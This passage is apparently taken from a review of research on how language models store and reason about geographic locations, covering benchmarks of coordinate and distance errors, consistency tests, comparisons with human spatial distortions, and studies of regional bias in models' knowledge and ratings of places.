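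Most tests from 2025 and 2026 use something other than a plain list of cities, and none appears to report a median error for such a list. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) tested models on written descriptions that locate a spot relative to other places. GPT-5 had a median error of 7 km, but a minority of very large misses raised its mean error to 159 km. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had median errors of 10 and 11 km. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, did better than all three after training on the task.

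*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 located the grants with a mean error of 23 km, compared with 71 km for an analyst using mapping software. Combining five answers from the same model reduced the error to 19 km.

Combining answers removes only the part of the error that varies from one answer to the next, not the part that stays constant. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) measured both parts by asking two models 100 times for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. GPT-4o's typical error was 268 m, and the average of its 100 answers was still about 218 m off. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly the same answer each time, about 316 m too far north, so averaging would hardly help. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that better-known landmarks north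 of the column pulled the answers towards them. The column is an easy case because its coordinates are published online, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately models can locate small towns.

### From coordinates to places

GPT-4 did much worse on the reverse task. When Roberts and colleagues gave it the settlements' coordinates, it usually named the wrong settlement.

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) repeated this test with 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced. Depending on the model, the answers had the right country 59% to 97% of the time, the right province or state 26% to 73%, and the right city 1% to 23%. Wrong answers were often a famous city in the right country. The scoring is strict, because each city has a single reference point and a neighbouring suburb counts as wrong.

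Truong and colleagues tested whether models had memorised pairs of coordinates and names by shifting the coordinates at random, typically by up to about a kilometre. Accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that the models rely on general geographic knowledge. However, the test rules out only a lookup of exact digits. A model could still match the shifted coordinates to the nearest entry in a memorised list, since most towns are much more than a kilometre apart.

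Another of their tests shows more clearly that the models had not memorised GeoNames, the database behind the questions, as a table. They gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for the longitude. The models' answers were within 0.1 degrees (at most 11 km) of the correct longitude only 8% of the time on average, and 12% of the time for the best model.

Abbasi and colleagues laid a grid of 840 points over Austria, 10 km apart, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which federal state each point was in. Most of the points have no name that the models could have memorized. GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 86%. Answering "Lower Austria", the largest state, every time would score 23%. Neither model reproduced the shapes of the states, and GPT-4o assigned more than half of Salzburg to other states.

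They also asked for the elevation of each point. Both models captured the general pattern of mountains and lowlands but tended to underestimate heights, by 114 m on average for GPT-4o and 44 m for Gemini. Some errors exceeded 1,200 m.

### Maps of land and water

An informal experiment from 2025 did something similar for the whole Earth. The experimenter took points at regular steps of latitude and longitude and asked dozens of models, one point at a time, whether the location was over land or water. A step of 2 degrees, used for most of the maps, takes 16,200 questions. For each point, the experimenter read off the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers and computed

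land score = P("Land") / [P("Land") + P("Water")]

Each score set the brightness of one pixel in a world map. Some companies do not reveal the probabilities behind these scores, so for most of their models the experimenter asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" answers as the score.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models show the effect of size most clearly. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. At 1.5 billion parameters, the map had some land in the north-east and little in the south-west. At 7 billion, it showed the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania as smooth blobs. Africa and South America became recognisable at the next size up. The largest models of several families produced maps of the continents with fairly sharp coastlines.

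Model size only partly explained the quality of the maps. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, produced a worse map than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1's map was among the best, but the map from its smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, reproduced little of the geography.

The effects of later training also varied. A Qwen model trained further on programming did much worse than the ordinary version, while a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to write mathematical proofs kept its map almost unchanged. Another group's further training of the largest Llama 3.1 model mainly made its answers more confident. These results are only suggestive, because the experimenter compared the maps by eye, without scoring them, and did not test base models.

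One reader, Leo, objected that the training text probably includes large tables of coordinates, such as GeoNames and OpenStreetMap, and that the maps might only show which patterns survive from those tables, not an understanding of the Earth. Another reader had asked earlier whether the maps came only from geographic data in the training text. The experimenter replied that the small models drew large smooth blobs, not spikes of land around populated places, and took this as a sign of some internal notion of distance.

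The blobs show that the models generalise between points, but they could be generalising from coordinate tables. Nearly all the places in such tables are on land, so a model could answer "Land" whenever the coordinates resemble those in its training data, and "Water" otherwise. It could do this without representing the distances between places, or even their names.

The maps may also understate what models know. A person who could sketch the continents from memory might struggle to say what lies at 14° south, 52° west. Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for about 50 points along the outline of a country, river, lake or continent. The outlines were usually in about the right place, but many had the wrong shape or crossed over themselves. The outline of Australia improved after several rounds of feedback.

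### Distances between cities

Roberts and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for straight-line distances between pairs of cities, using 40 pairs for each continent and population group. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true distance.

| Continent | Under 20,000 people | Under 100,000 | Under 500,000 | Over 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17 | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| North America | 51 | 52 | 11 | 13 |
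| South America | 32 | 45 | 29 | 20 |
| Asia | 34 | 27 | 25 | 18 |
| Africa | 33 | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| Oceania | 21 | 26 | 12 | 0.6 |

These figures depend a good deal on the choice of cities. On another sample of European cities with more than 100,000 people, GPT-4's average error was 23%. This is still far better than guessing, since shuffling the true distances among the pairs in that sample gave an error of 152%.

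Errors were generally larger for small places. The 0.6% error for large cities in Oceania is unusually low, probably because of memorization. Only a handful of cities there have more than 500,000 people, and many web pages give the distance from Sydney to Melbourne or Perth.

Bhandari and colleagues tested distance words as well as numbers. They had the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA complete phrases such as "Albany, New York is near" for 93 American cities. The model named close cities more often than distant ones (a rank correlation of −0.33 between distance and naming frequency). When "and" replaced "near", the correlation was much weaker (−0.12). They conclude that the model has genuine geospatial awareness. But writers usually use "near" for cities that are close together, so the model could have learned which names follow the word without learning where the cities are.

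### What it takes for answers to fit one map

Checking each answer against the truth shows how much a model knows, but not whether its knowledge forms a single picture. For that, researchers need metric consistency, which asks whether a set of stated distances and directions could all be true of one arrangement of points on the globe. If d(A, B) is the distance a model gives from A to B, two conditions are

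d(A, B) = d(B, A)

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

The second, the triangle inequality, holds because a detour through B cannot be shorter than the direct path.

Suppose a model says that A is 400 km from B, B is 500 km from C, and A is 1,000 km from C. These answers cannot all be right, because the route from A to C through B would be 100 km shorter than the direct distance. At least one answer must be off by 33 km or more, but each could still look reasonable on its own. If the true distances were 440, 540 and 970 km, the errors would be 9%, 7% and 3%, smaller than GPT-4's average error for most groups in the table.

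The triangle inequality also misses many errors. If the first two distances are 400 and 500 km, any third distance from 100 to 900 km satisfies it. The test is most sensitive when the three cities lie nearly in a line.

The wording of the question matters too. A model that gives a road distance for one pair and straight-line distances for the other two could fail the test even if all three figures are correct.

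Swapping the two places in a question should reverse the direction in the answer. If Lille is north of Marseille, Marseille must be south of Lille. The two bearings should differ by 180° on a flat map, but they may not over long distances on a globe. The shortest path from Paris to Tokyo starts at a bearing of about 33°, east of north, and the path back starts at about 333°, west of north. A test that required a difference of 180° would mark these correct answers as inconsistent.

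A model's distances can be consistent for every group of three places and still not fit together on one map. Suppose a model says that four towns are all 100 km from each other. Any three of them form an equilateral triangle, but all four can't be placed on a flat map. On the globe, four places can be equally far apart only if that distance is about 12,170 km. A full test therefore requires finding the layout on a sphere that best fits all the answers and measuring how much disagreement remains.

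### Why accurate answers are not enough

True distances are always consistent with each other, so a model that had memorised each one from a different web page would pass every test above without having an internal map. A person could likewise learn a table of distances without knowing where any of the cities are.

A model can memorise the distances between only a limited number of city pairs. The 93 cities in Bhandari and colleagues' American list form 4,278 pairs, but 186 coordinates are enough to fix all their positions. The 3,527 cities in their world list form more than six million pairs. Few of these distances can appear in any text, so a model that got randomly chosen pairs of small cities right would have to work them out. Obscure pairs are therefore a better test of this ability than famous ones.

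Mistakes about obscure places can be more informative than correct answers. Suppose a small town lies halfway between a western and an eastern city, 300 km from each. A model with a map that puts the town 100 km too far east should give 400 km to the western city and 200 km to the eastern one. A model without a map might give 400 km for both, which also satisfies the triangle inequality. With distances to twenty cities in different directions, a researcher could check whether one wrong position explains all the errors. Ernest Davis's proposal to ask for distances from cities that a probe misplaces uses the same idea.

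Newer models complicate the test because they can calculate distances and bearings from coordinates. Given two pairs of coordinates and no tools, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both distance and bearing in Truong and colleagues' benchmark. Such a model could recall the coordinates of two towns and apply the haversine formula. Its answers would then fit a single layout, but that layout would consist of remembered coordinates and might be unrelated to the positions a probe finds. Researchers could check for this by comparing each distance a model states with the distance implied by the coordinates it gives for the same two places.

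Consistent answers could also come from separate facts that the model combines when asked. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied this with relationships stated in a prompt, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when the names were random strings. By copying parts of the activations from one run into another, Qin and colleagues found that the models mainly stored links between pairs and combined them later, rather than placing everyone in a global coordinate system in advance. Geography learned during training may work differently, but the experiment shows that correct inferences do not prove that a model has a map.

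### Tests of consistency so far

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the distances that current models state satisfy the triangle inequality, or of how closely they fit a single layout on the globe. The closest recent test, in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026), used pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X west of Y?" and "Is X east of Y?", where the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no. The places were 506 wards, which are small electoral districts, in English cities. Other questions asked whether two wards were close together or shared a border.

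The table shows results for four of the eight models. The last column follows from the other two, because a model that gives the same answer to both questions gets exactly one right.

| Model | Single questions right | Both right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 26% | 59% |
| Ministral 8B | 53% | 23% | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48% | 11% | 74% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49% | 0.3% | 98% |
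| Tossing a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Only Llama got both questions right more often than coin flipping would, and the margin was small. The smallest model in the table gave the same answer to almost every pair. When the models reasoned before answering, all eight got both questions right more often, and the best reached 41%. In a multiple-choice version of the test, reasoning had the opposite effect.

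Accuracy near 50% means that the models mostly lacked information about where the wards were, so these results are weak evidence about how models arrange places they can locate. Questions about closeness have another problem, because "close" has no fixed meaning. Radouane and colleagues estimated the distance at which each model's answers switched from "close" to "far". For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 17 km in yes-or-no questions and 43 km in multiple-choice ones. A fairer test would use places that the model can roughly locate and ask for numerical answers.

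Bhandari and colleagues came closer to testing a single layout. They asked LLaMA for the distance between each pair of 93 American cities and used multidimensional scaling to turn the answers into a flat layout. They then aligned the layout with the real map using 92 of the cities and measured how far the remaining city was from its true position. The table gives the average error after leaving out each of the 93 cities in turn.

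| Source of the distances | Mean error |
|---|---|
| True distances | 190 km |
| Distances stated by LLaMA | 347 km |
| How often LLaMA named one city after "near" the other | 751 km |
| How often the two cities share a sentence in web text | 1,237 km |
| Random | 1,440 km |

Even the true distances gave an error of 190 km, probably because the alignment used the same scale for latitude and longitude, although a degree of longitude in the United States is only about four-fifths as long as a degree of latitude. LLaMA's answers therefore came fairly close to the best possible result, and their correlation with the true distances was 0.92.

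This shows that the answers contain enough information to draw a good map, but not that they are consistent with each other. Each city has 92 distances and only two coordinates, so errors in separately remembered distances would largely cancel out. The program also started its search with the other 92 cities in their true positions, which may have helped. To measure consistency, Bhandari and colleagues would have had to report how much the stated distances differed from those in the layout, and compare that with the difference that independent errors of the same size would produce.

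### Distances between embeddings

A related study measures the distances between cities inside models. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, defined the semantic distance between two cities as

D_sem = 1 − cos(city 1, city 2)

where each city is represented by its embedding. They then tested how well a straight line relates semantic distance to real distance among the 50 largest cities of each continent. R² was low almost everywhere. For Llama 3 it was 0.27 in Asia, 0.18 in Europe and 0.08 in Africa. The best general-purpose model, an OpenAI text embedding model, reached 0.38 in Asia and 0.17 in Africa.

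Low R² values from cosine similarity do not conflict with the high R² of linear probes, because the cosine also reflects everything else that makes two cities alike, such as their size or language. The low values are therefore poor evidence that a model would state the wrong distance.

GeoLM, a version of BERT trained further on sentences about neighbouring places in OpenStreetMap, had the highest R² in Europe (0.37). But when Decoupes and colleagues asked it to fill in the countries of capital cities, it got none right. So a model can arrange cities by distance without being able to answer simple questions about them.

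To find regions that are too close to the rest of the world or too far from it, Decoupes and colleagues computed a distortion index:

index = (1 + D_sem) / (1 + D_geo)

where D_geo is the real distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Values above 1 are meant to show that the model puts cities too far apart, and values below 1 that it puts them too close. Cities in Oceania came out as abnormally close to the world's other large cities, and European ones as the most distant.

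Much of this pattern may come from the formula. Suppose a model puts every pair of cities at the same semantic distance, 0.3. A European city with an average D_geo of 0.4 then gets an index of 1.3/1.4, or 0.93, and an Australian city with 0.7 gets 1.3/1.7, or 0.76. Oceania looks too close only because it is remote. In all eight models for which Decoupes and colleagues list the index, the European average was 23% to 28% higher than the average for Oceania. The similarity of this gap across such different models suggests that the index mostly reflects actual geographic distances. The finding that BERT puts countries such as Burkina Faso and Mauritania unusually far from the world's largest cities does not have this problem, because it uses semantic distance alone.

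### Stated and decoded positions

If a model's answers and a probe's predictions both draw on one internal map, they should have similar errors. No published study appears to have compared those errors place by place. Decoupes and Guille obtained both the coordinates that models wrote for French towns and the coordinates that probes decoded from the same models, but reported the errors separately.

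To test whether a model's written coordinates come from the position that a probe decodes, a researcher could compare the directions of the two errors for each place. If the probe puts a town 80 km too far north-east, a model that uses the same position should also tend to write coordinates to the north-east of the town. Comparing average errors would not be enough, because both methods do better on well-known places whether or not they share a source. The comparison would have to allow for errors that arise in only one method, such as missing minus signs in written longitudes or the pull of ridge regression towards the average of its training places. Shared errors could still come from a misleading source in the training text, so a researcher would need an intervention to show that the decoded position produces the answer.

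## Human errors about geography compared with those of models

Psychologists have long used shared mistakes to study how people remember where places are. Someone who knows nothing about two cities could guess either way, so if most people make the same wrong choice, the way they store or work out locations is probably misleading them. Researchers have asked language models some of the same questions.

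### San Diego and Reno

Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, asked people in San Diego, California, to show the direction of Reno, Nevada, by drawing a line from memory on a circle with north at the top. Most drew it to the northeast, but Reno is northwest of San Diego. California lies mostly west of Nevada, but its southern end reaches farther east than Reno.

Across three experiments, people made large errors about the relative positions of places in different states or other units, and the errors tended to match the relative positions of the units. Stevens and Coupe concluded that people store the relation between two places directly only if both are in the same unit, and otherwise have to infer it. For example, San Diego is in California, Reno is in Nevada and California is west of Nevada, so people tend to infer, wrongly, that San Diego is west of Reno.

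### Continents in straight lines

*Distortions in Memory for Maps* (Tversky, 1981) traced other errors to the way people see shapes. A continent on a map is an irregular shape on a plain background. Its exact position is hard to remember, so people remember it relative to nearby shapes and the edges of the map. They remember two shapes as more nearly in line than they are, which Tversky called alignment, and a tilted shape as closer to upright than it is, which she called rotation.

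Stanford students drew the directions between pairs of cities chosen to trigger these errors. The remaining students in each row of the table drew a line exactly along a compass axis, which Tversky counted as neither correct nor incorrect.

| Cities | Predicted mistake | Made it | Correct or erred the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia and Rome | Rome is farther south | 78% | 10% |
| Chicago and Monaco | Monaco is farther south | 64% | 22% |
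| New York and Santiago | Santiago is farther west | 80% | 18% |
| Oakland and San Jose | Oakland is farther east | 71% | 20% |

The first three pairs test alignment. People remember Europe as level with the United States, though most of it lies farther north, and South America as directly south of the United States, though most of it lies farther east. The last pair tests rotation, because people remember San Francisco Bay as running north to south when it runs from northwest to southeast.

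The errors also appeared in tasks that did not involve drawing a direction. Of 115 students, 65% preferred an altered map, in which North and South America were more closely aligned, to the correct one. When 60 students placed a cutout of South America in a frame, 75% set it too upright. Glicksohn (1994), in *Rotation, Orientation and Cognitive Mapping*, predicted and found a 15-degree rotation in people's judgements of directions to cities in Israel. But *How Do Regional Categories Affect the Potential for Rotation Distortion* (2013) found that rotation errors change when the cities belong to different regions, and concluded that regional categories take priority over the remembered shape.

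### Latitudes by region

Friedman and Brown (2000) doubted that people mentally shift whole continents. In *Reasoning About Geography*, 60 students in Alberta estimated the latitudes of 34 cities in North America and 34 in Europe and North Africa. If the students had pictured all of Europe too far south, their estimates for every European city should have been off by a similar amount.

The students' latitude estimates fell into groups with sharp breaks between them. North America split into Canada, the northern United States, the southern United States and Mexico, and the Old World into north-central Europe, the Mediterranean and North Africa. The students put Mediterranean cities much too far south but had a more realistic idea of northern Europe. They grouped Nice and Marseille with Paris, presumably because they thought of France as a northern country, and Milan with the Mediterranean.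 As a result, their estimates put Milan south of Nice, although it is almost two degrees farther north.

Friedman and Brown think people reach such estimates by reasoning from general knowledge rather than by consulting a mental map. Someone who knows that Greece is warm and that warm countries tend to be near the equator might guess that Athens is at 15° north, when it is at 38°. Four of Tversky's five transatlantic pairs combined a city in the northern United States with one in southern Europe. When Friedman and Brown repeated the direction task, they found the error with pairs of this kind but not when both cities came from northern groups or both from southern ones.

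They also suggest that people's estimates move towards the centre of a region, and more so the less they know about the particular city. A simple way to write this is

estimate = w · (the city's own position) + (1 − w) · (centre of its region)

where w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for familiar cities. San Diego is at 117.2° west and Reno at 119.8°, while the centres of California and Nevada are at about 119.4° and 116.7°. With w = 0.6, the estimates are 118.1° for San Diego and 118.6° for Reno, so Reno is still farther west. With w = 0.4, they are 118.5° and 117.9°, and the order reverses. Stevens and Coupe's account resembles the extreme case of w = 0, in which only the states matter.

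### Fourteen questions for three older models

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the region error. They wrote 14 questions of the form "What is the intercardinal direction from Portland, Oregon to Toronto, Canada?" (northeast is an intercardinal direction). In seven trigger questions, the relative positions of the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer. The other seven questions were controls. Each model answered every question ten times.

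The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, are now old. The last column of the table leaves out three trigger questions whose scoring is open to dispute.

| Model | Controls | Trigger questions | Trigger questions without the disputed three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 33% | 58% |
| Llama-2-70B | 89% | 7% | 13% |

The disputed questions are Portland to Toronto, Monaco to Chicago and Rome to Philadelphia. No model got any of them right in ten attempts. For Rome to Philadelphia, the models usually answered northwest, while the expected answer was southwest because Philadelphia is slightly farther south. But the shortest path on a globe starts out northwest, at a bearing of about 301°. The models' usual answers to the other two questions also match the initial direction of the shortest path. A model that answers in a word or two probably hasn't calculated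 this direction, but its answer is not clearly a mistake. Friedman and Brown's latitude task avoids this ambiguity.

The trigger questions were also harder because their directions were closer to the nearest compass axis, at 12 degrees on average compared with 19 for the controls, which makes it easier to pick the wrong side. In six of the seven trigger questions, most wrong answers still had the main direction right. For example, Toronto is almost due east of Portland on a flat map, and the models said northeast.

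Fourteen questions is a small sample, and asking each one ten times adds little information because in 35 of the 42 combinations of model and question, the model was right either every time or never. If each question counts once, GPT-4 was mostly right on two of the seven trigger questions and six of the seven controls. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gaps for the two weaker models are less likely to be due to chance.

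In a companion study, *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), the same researchers gave GPT-4 questions based on other human errors. GPT-4 always answered that Pittsburgh is closer to Philadelphia than New Haven is, although Pittsburgh is about 200 km farther away. Pittsburgh and Philadelphia are both in Pennsylvania, and people also tend to underestimate distances within a state. GPT-4 also always put San Diego farther west than Fresno, an error people can make if they remember the California coast as running north to south. The study used only two questions designed to trigger each type of error, and the researchers say it is not a statistically valid assessment.

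### Results for newer models

Truong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the companion study's 22 questions. It answered 70% of the ten questions about the region error correctly, compared with 75% for GPT-4, so there is no sign of progress between the two models. Five of the ten questions were controls. If GPT-4.1 got all of those right, it answered only two of the five trigger questions correctly.

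GPT-4.1 got all ten right when the prompt included the cities' coordinates. It can therefore compare positions it is given, but it doesn't seem to recall and compare them unprompted. Fulman and colleagues noticed something similar in GPT-4, which printed correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto but still gave the direction they counted as wrong.

GPT-4.1 got none of the eight questions about relative distance and rotation right, with or without coordinates. Truong and colleagues attribute this to deeper limits in spatial reasoning, but a scoring problem seems more likely. Four of the eight are control questions with only two possible answers, and the older GPT-4 got three of these controls right every time. GPT-4.1 also scored 84% on a separate, harder test of identifying which of four cities is closest to a fifth.

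Difficulty with intercardinal directions could also have lowered models' scores on all of Fulman and colleagues' questions, but it can't explain the gap between the two halves, since the controls asked for intercardinal directions as well. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, tested 28 models on 5,760 questions that involve no real places, such as where the lake is for someone walking along its east shore. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 92% right. Nearly all the models did worse on intercardinal directions than on north, south, east and west, as people reportedly do too.

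No comparable results appear to exist for the leading models of late 2026. These models can work out directions from coordinates they recall, so a fair test of how they store locations would have to make them answer immediately.

### Copied mistakes or storage by region

A model might wrongly place Reno east of San Diego because people have written that it is. Or it might have learned only true statements, such as that California is west of Nevada, and wrongly applied them to individual cities. Or the positions it stores for cities might be too close to the centres of their regions. Fulman and colleagues consider inherited mistakes, simplified descriptions and the models' own tendency to follow associations, and say their approach may not be able to tell these sources of error apart.

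There is some evidence that people's geographic judgements are related to patterns in text. Gatti and colleagues asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities was farther north. The difference in the cities' true latitudes best predicted the students' accuracy, but the difference in "linguistic latitude", computed from word vectors, was a slightly better predictor of their speed. Both measures used only the size of the difference, not its direction, so the result does not show that estimates from text get the same pairs wrong as people do.

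Other findings make it plausible that models store locations by region. Probes recover the order of places within a country only weakly, and Qin and colleagues found that models mainly store links between pairs of places and combine them when asked. A model that combined "Reno is in Nevada" with "California is west of Nevada" would make the inference that Stevens and Coupe described.

Neither explanation fully fits the answers to individual questions. GPT-3.5 was right about San Diego and Reno eight times out of ten but never about Memphis and Milwaukee, where the states are also misleading. GPT-4 was right about the first pair twice and the second pair ten times. If the models had relied only on the states, they should have failed both questions. San Diego and Reno is also a well-known example, so the training text probably contains the correction as well as the mistake.

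One control, which asks for the direction from New York to Quito, may be more informative. The correct answer is southwest, which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gave every time, but GPT-4 answered southeast every time. GPT-4's answer fits a region rule, because South America lies mostly to the southeast of North America. It does not fit the human alignment error, which moves South America west and would have led to the right answer. Testing many more pairs on which the two errors predict opposite answers would help distinguish a model that reproduces human errors from one that relies on regions.

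Little-known places allow a more general test. Blythe, in southeastern California, is 4.6 degrees of longitude east of Yerington, in western Nevada. Probably almost nobody has written about the direction between them, so a model is unlikely to have learned a mistake about it from text. Over many such pairs, accuracy should be about 50% if the model has no information about where the towns are, and lower if it infers their direction from the positions of the states. In the second case, errors should become more frequent as the towns become more obscure. Two hundred pairs would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 40% from guessing, since the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 47%. The control pairs would need the same distances and angles as the trigger pairs.

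A score below half would still have two possible explanations. The model might store locations mostly by region, or it might represent both towns' locations accurately and use the states only as a shortcut when asked for a direction. Researchers could check this by asking for each town's coordinates separately. If the model stores locations mostly by region, the longitudes it gives should also be shifted towards the centres of California and Nevada, and so should the positions a probe decodes. If the coordinates are accurate and only the directions are wrong, as GPT-4's answers about Portland and Toronto suggest, the error comes from how the model answers the question.

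## Regional differences in the accuracy of models' geographic knowledge

A model might place a town in Malawi 400 km from its true position, misstate Malawi's unemployment rate, and rate the town's residents low on intelligence. These are separate problems, though discussions of geographic bias often merge them. Only the position and the unemployment rate have true values to check against, and a model can improve on one problem without improving on the others.

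### Location errors by continent

Godey and colleagues grouped the errors of their probes by country and continent. In the Pythia models, the average squared error fell on every continent as the models grew. To measure how evenly the errors were spread, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For N regions with errors x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

Gini = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N · Σxᵢ)

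where the upper sum runs over all pairs of regions, counted in both orders. It is 0 if every region has the same error and close to 1 if one region out of many has nearly all of it. (Godey and colleagues print the formula without the 2, which doubles every value but does not affect whether it rises.)

The coefficient rose with model size, across both countries and continents. An example with two imaginary regions shows how it can rise while errors fall everywhere.

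| Model | Error in region A | Error in region B | Difference | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Larger | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0.33 |

The error falls by four-fifths in region A and two-thirds in region B. The difference between their errors shrinks by more than half, but region B's error goes from three times region A's to five times. A rising Gini coefficient therefore means that larger models improved proportionally more where accuracy was already higher.

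Pythia-1B had its largest errors in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and its smallest at the latitudes of Europe and North America. Part of this pattern may come from the probe, since ridge regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average location in its training data. If that average were at 10° east and the probe pulled every prediction a tenth of the way towards it, Lyon would move by about half a degree of longitude and Auckland by more than 16 degrees. Squaring the errors widens this gap. Oceania would therefore have larger errors even if the model represented its towns as accurately as French ones, though it is less clear that this pull would make the coefficient rise with model size.

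Godey and colleagues also found larger errors for places further south, although this link weakened slowly as the models grew. To measure coverage, they counted country names in 3.5 million documents from the Pile, Pythia's training data. Places in countries with more mentions had smaller errors, but the correlation was mild and, in the smallest model, not statistically significant. The population of a place had no correlation with its error, which is surprising because countries with more people did get more mentions (a correlation of 0.52).

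Truong and colleagues also found regional gaps in models' answers. When models had to name the city at given coordinates, average accuracy was 14.7% in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. The strict scoring may explain part of the gap, since cities are close together in much of Asia, which makes near misses more likely. But East Asia was also 16 points behind North America across all eight tasks that required knowledge of real places. Oceania was only one point behind, unlike in Godey and colleagues' results, which suggests that their probe or choice of places made models' knowledge of Oceania look worse than it is.

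The gaps were much smaller in tasks that required only calculation. Accuracy at computing distances from given coordinates ranged from 75% to 83% across regions. The regional gaps therefore come more from missing information about places than from a weaker ability to reason about them.

### World Bank statistics for 200 countries

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, tested how well models recall facts about countries. They chose 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes for almost every country, including population, unemployment, maternal mortality, access to electricity and carbon dioxide emissions per person. This gave 2,225 questions, which they put to 20 models released in 2023, from the small Phi-2 to GPT-4. They scored a model's answer a against the true value b with

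error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

which is 0 for an exact answer and never exceeds 1.

| Group of countries | Mean error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and 13 of them were European. The 15 with the highest errors were all low-income, and their errors were nearly three times as large. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, which was usually far larger than the gap when countries were grouped at random.

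But the questions were not equally hard for all countries. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answered "100%" would do well there without any knowledge of the country. The same miss also produces a larger relative error when the true value is small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model's answer is 0.2, the error is 0.5, but a miss of the same size for a country that emits 15 tonnes gives an error of less than 0.01. Emissions were among the statistics with the largest gaps. These effects probably inflate the averages, but they can't easily explain all of the results, because error rose as income fell for nearly every individual statistic.

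As with the probes, population explained little. Error had no significant correlation with a country's population or its total GDP. The strongest correlation was with GDP per employed person (−0.40).

### Links between countries in different languages

Models also hold information about which countries belong together. In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023) studied this in three small models: GPT-2 and the multilingual mGPT and BLOOM. For each of 67 countries, they collected 100 news sentences that mentioned the country and 300 that mentioned no country. They then found the neurons that best separated the two sets and linked the countries whose lists of neurons overlapped most.

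The resulting networks resembled the real world. With English sentences, about half of the countries in each model were connected to real neighbours within two steps. Latin American, African and European countries formed groups, but Australia, New Zealand and Canada also appeared together, so the links reflect culture as well as distance. Masking the names of countries, people and organisations in the sentences did not weaken the pattern, and strengthened it in mGPT.

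Faisal and Anastasopoulos then translated the same sentences into other languages. French gave results similar to English, but the multilingual models' scores were less than half as high in Russian, Greek or Korean. A model may therefore have information about which countries are neighbours but be able to use it only in some languages. Because the translations were automatic, poor wording could account for some of the difference.

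A few powerful countries dominated the text that the models generated. Faisal and Anastasopoulos generated about 112,000 sentences for each model and set of news articles, all from prompts that named a country, and matched the people, places and organisations in them to countries. In all eight languages, the ten most common countries took a larger share than in real news. The United States, one of 246 countries, accounted for about 11.5% of everything named. This figure may be too high, because the matching relied on Wikidata, a database that Faisal and Anastasopoulos describe as somewhat biased towards Western countries. The models seem to represent which countries are near each other more accurately than their writing suggests.

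### How models rate places and their residents

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, asked five models to rate 2,000 locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on a range of topics. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, its address and the names of nearby places. Some topics, such as population density and infant mortality, had true values. Others called for judgements of the residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic.

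On topics where their ratings could be compared with true values, the models ranked locations in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of up to 0.89. However, they ranked the population density of Africa and India too low, even though they could state the populations correctly when asked for numbers.

In their judgements, the models tended to rate residents of Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East low, and residents of Europe, North America and Australia high. An unbiased model would give every location the same rating, answer at random or refuse. Manvi and colleagues used infant survival as a measure of living conditions and found that its correlation with the ratings was as high as 0.70. As a control, they asked about quantities that hardly vary from place to place, such as body temperature, and the models showed little agreement.

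A correlation shows the order of the ratings but not how far apart they are. Manvi and colleagues therefore computed a bias score,

bias = ρ · MAD · a²

where ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of a rating from the mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. A model with a correlation of 0.5 and ratings that differ from the mean by 1 point on average scores 0.5 if it always answers and 0.125 if it refuses half the time. The table compares the average score with how accurately each model ranked infant mortality.

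| Model | Correlation with true infant mortality | Mean bias score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.74 | 0.54 |
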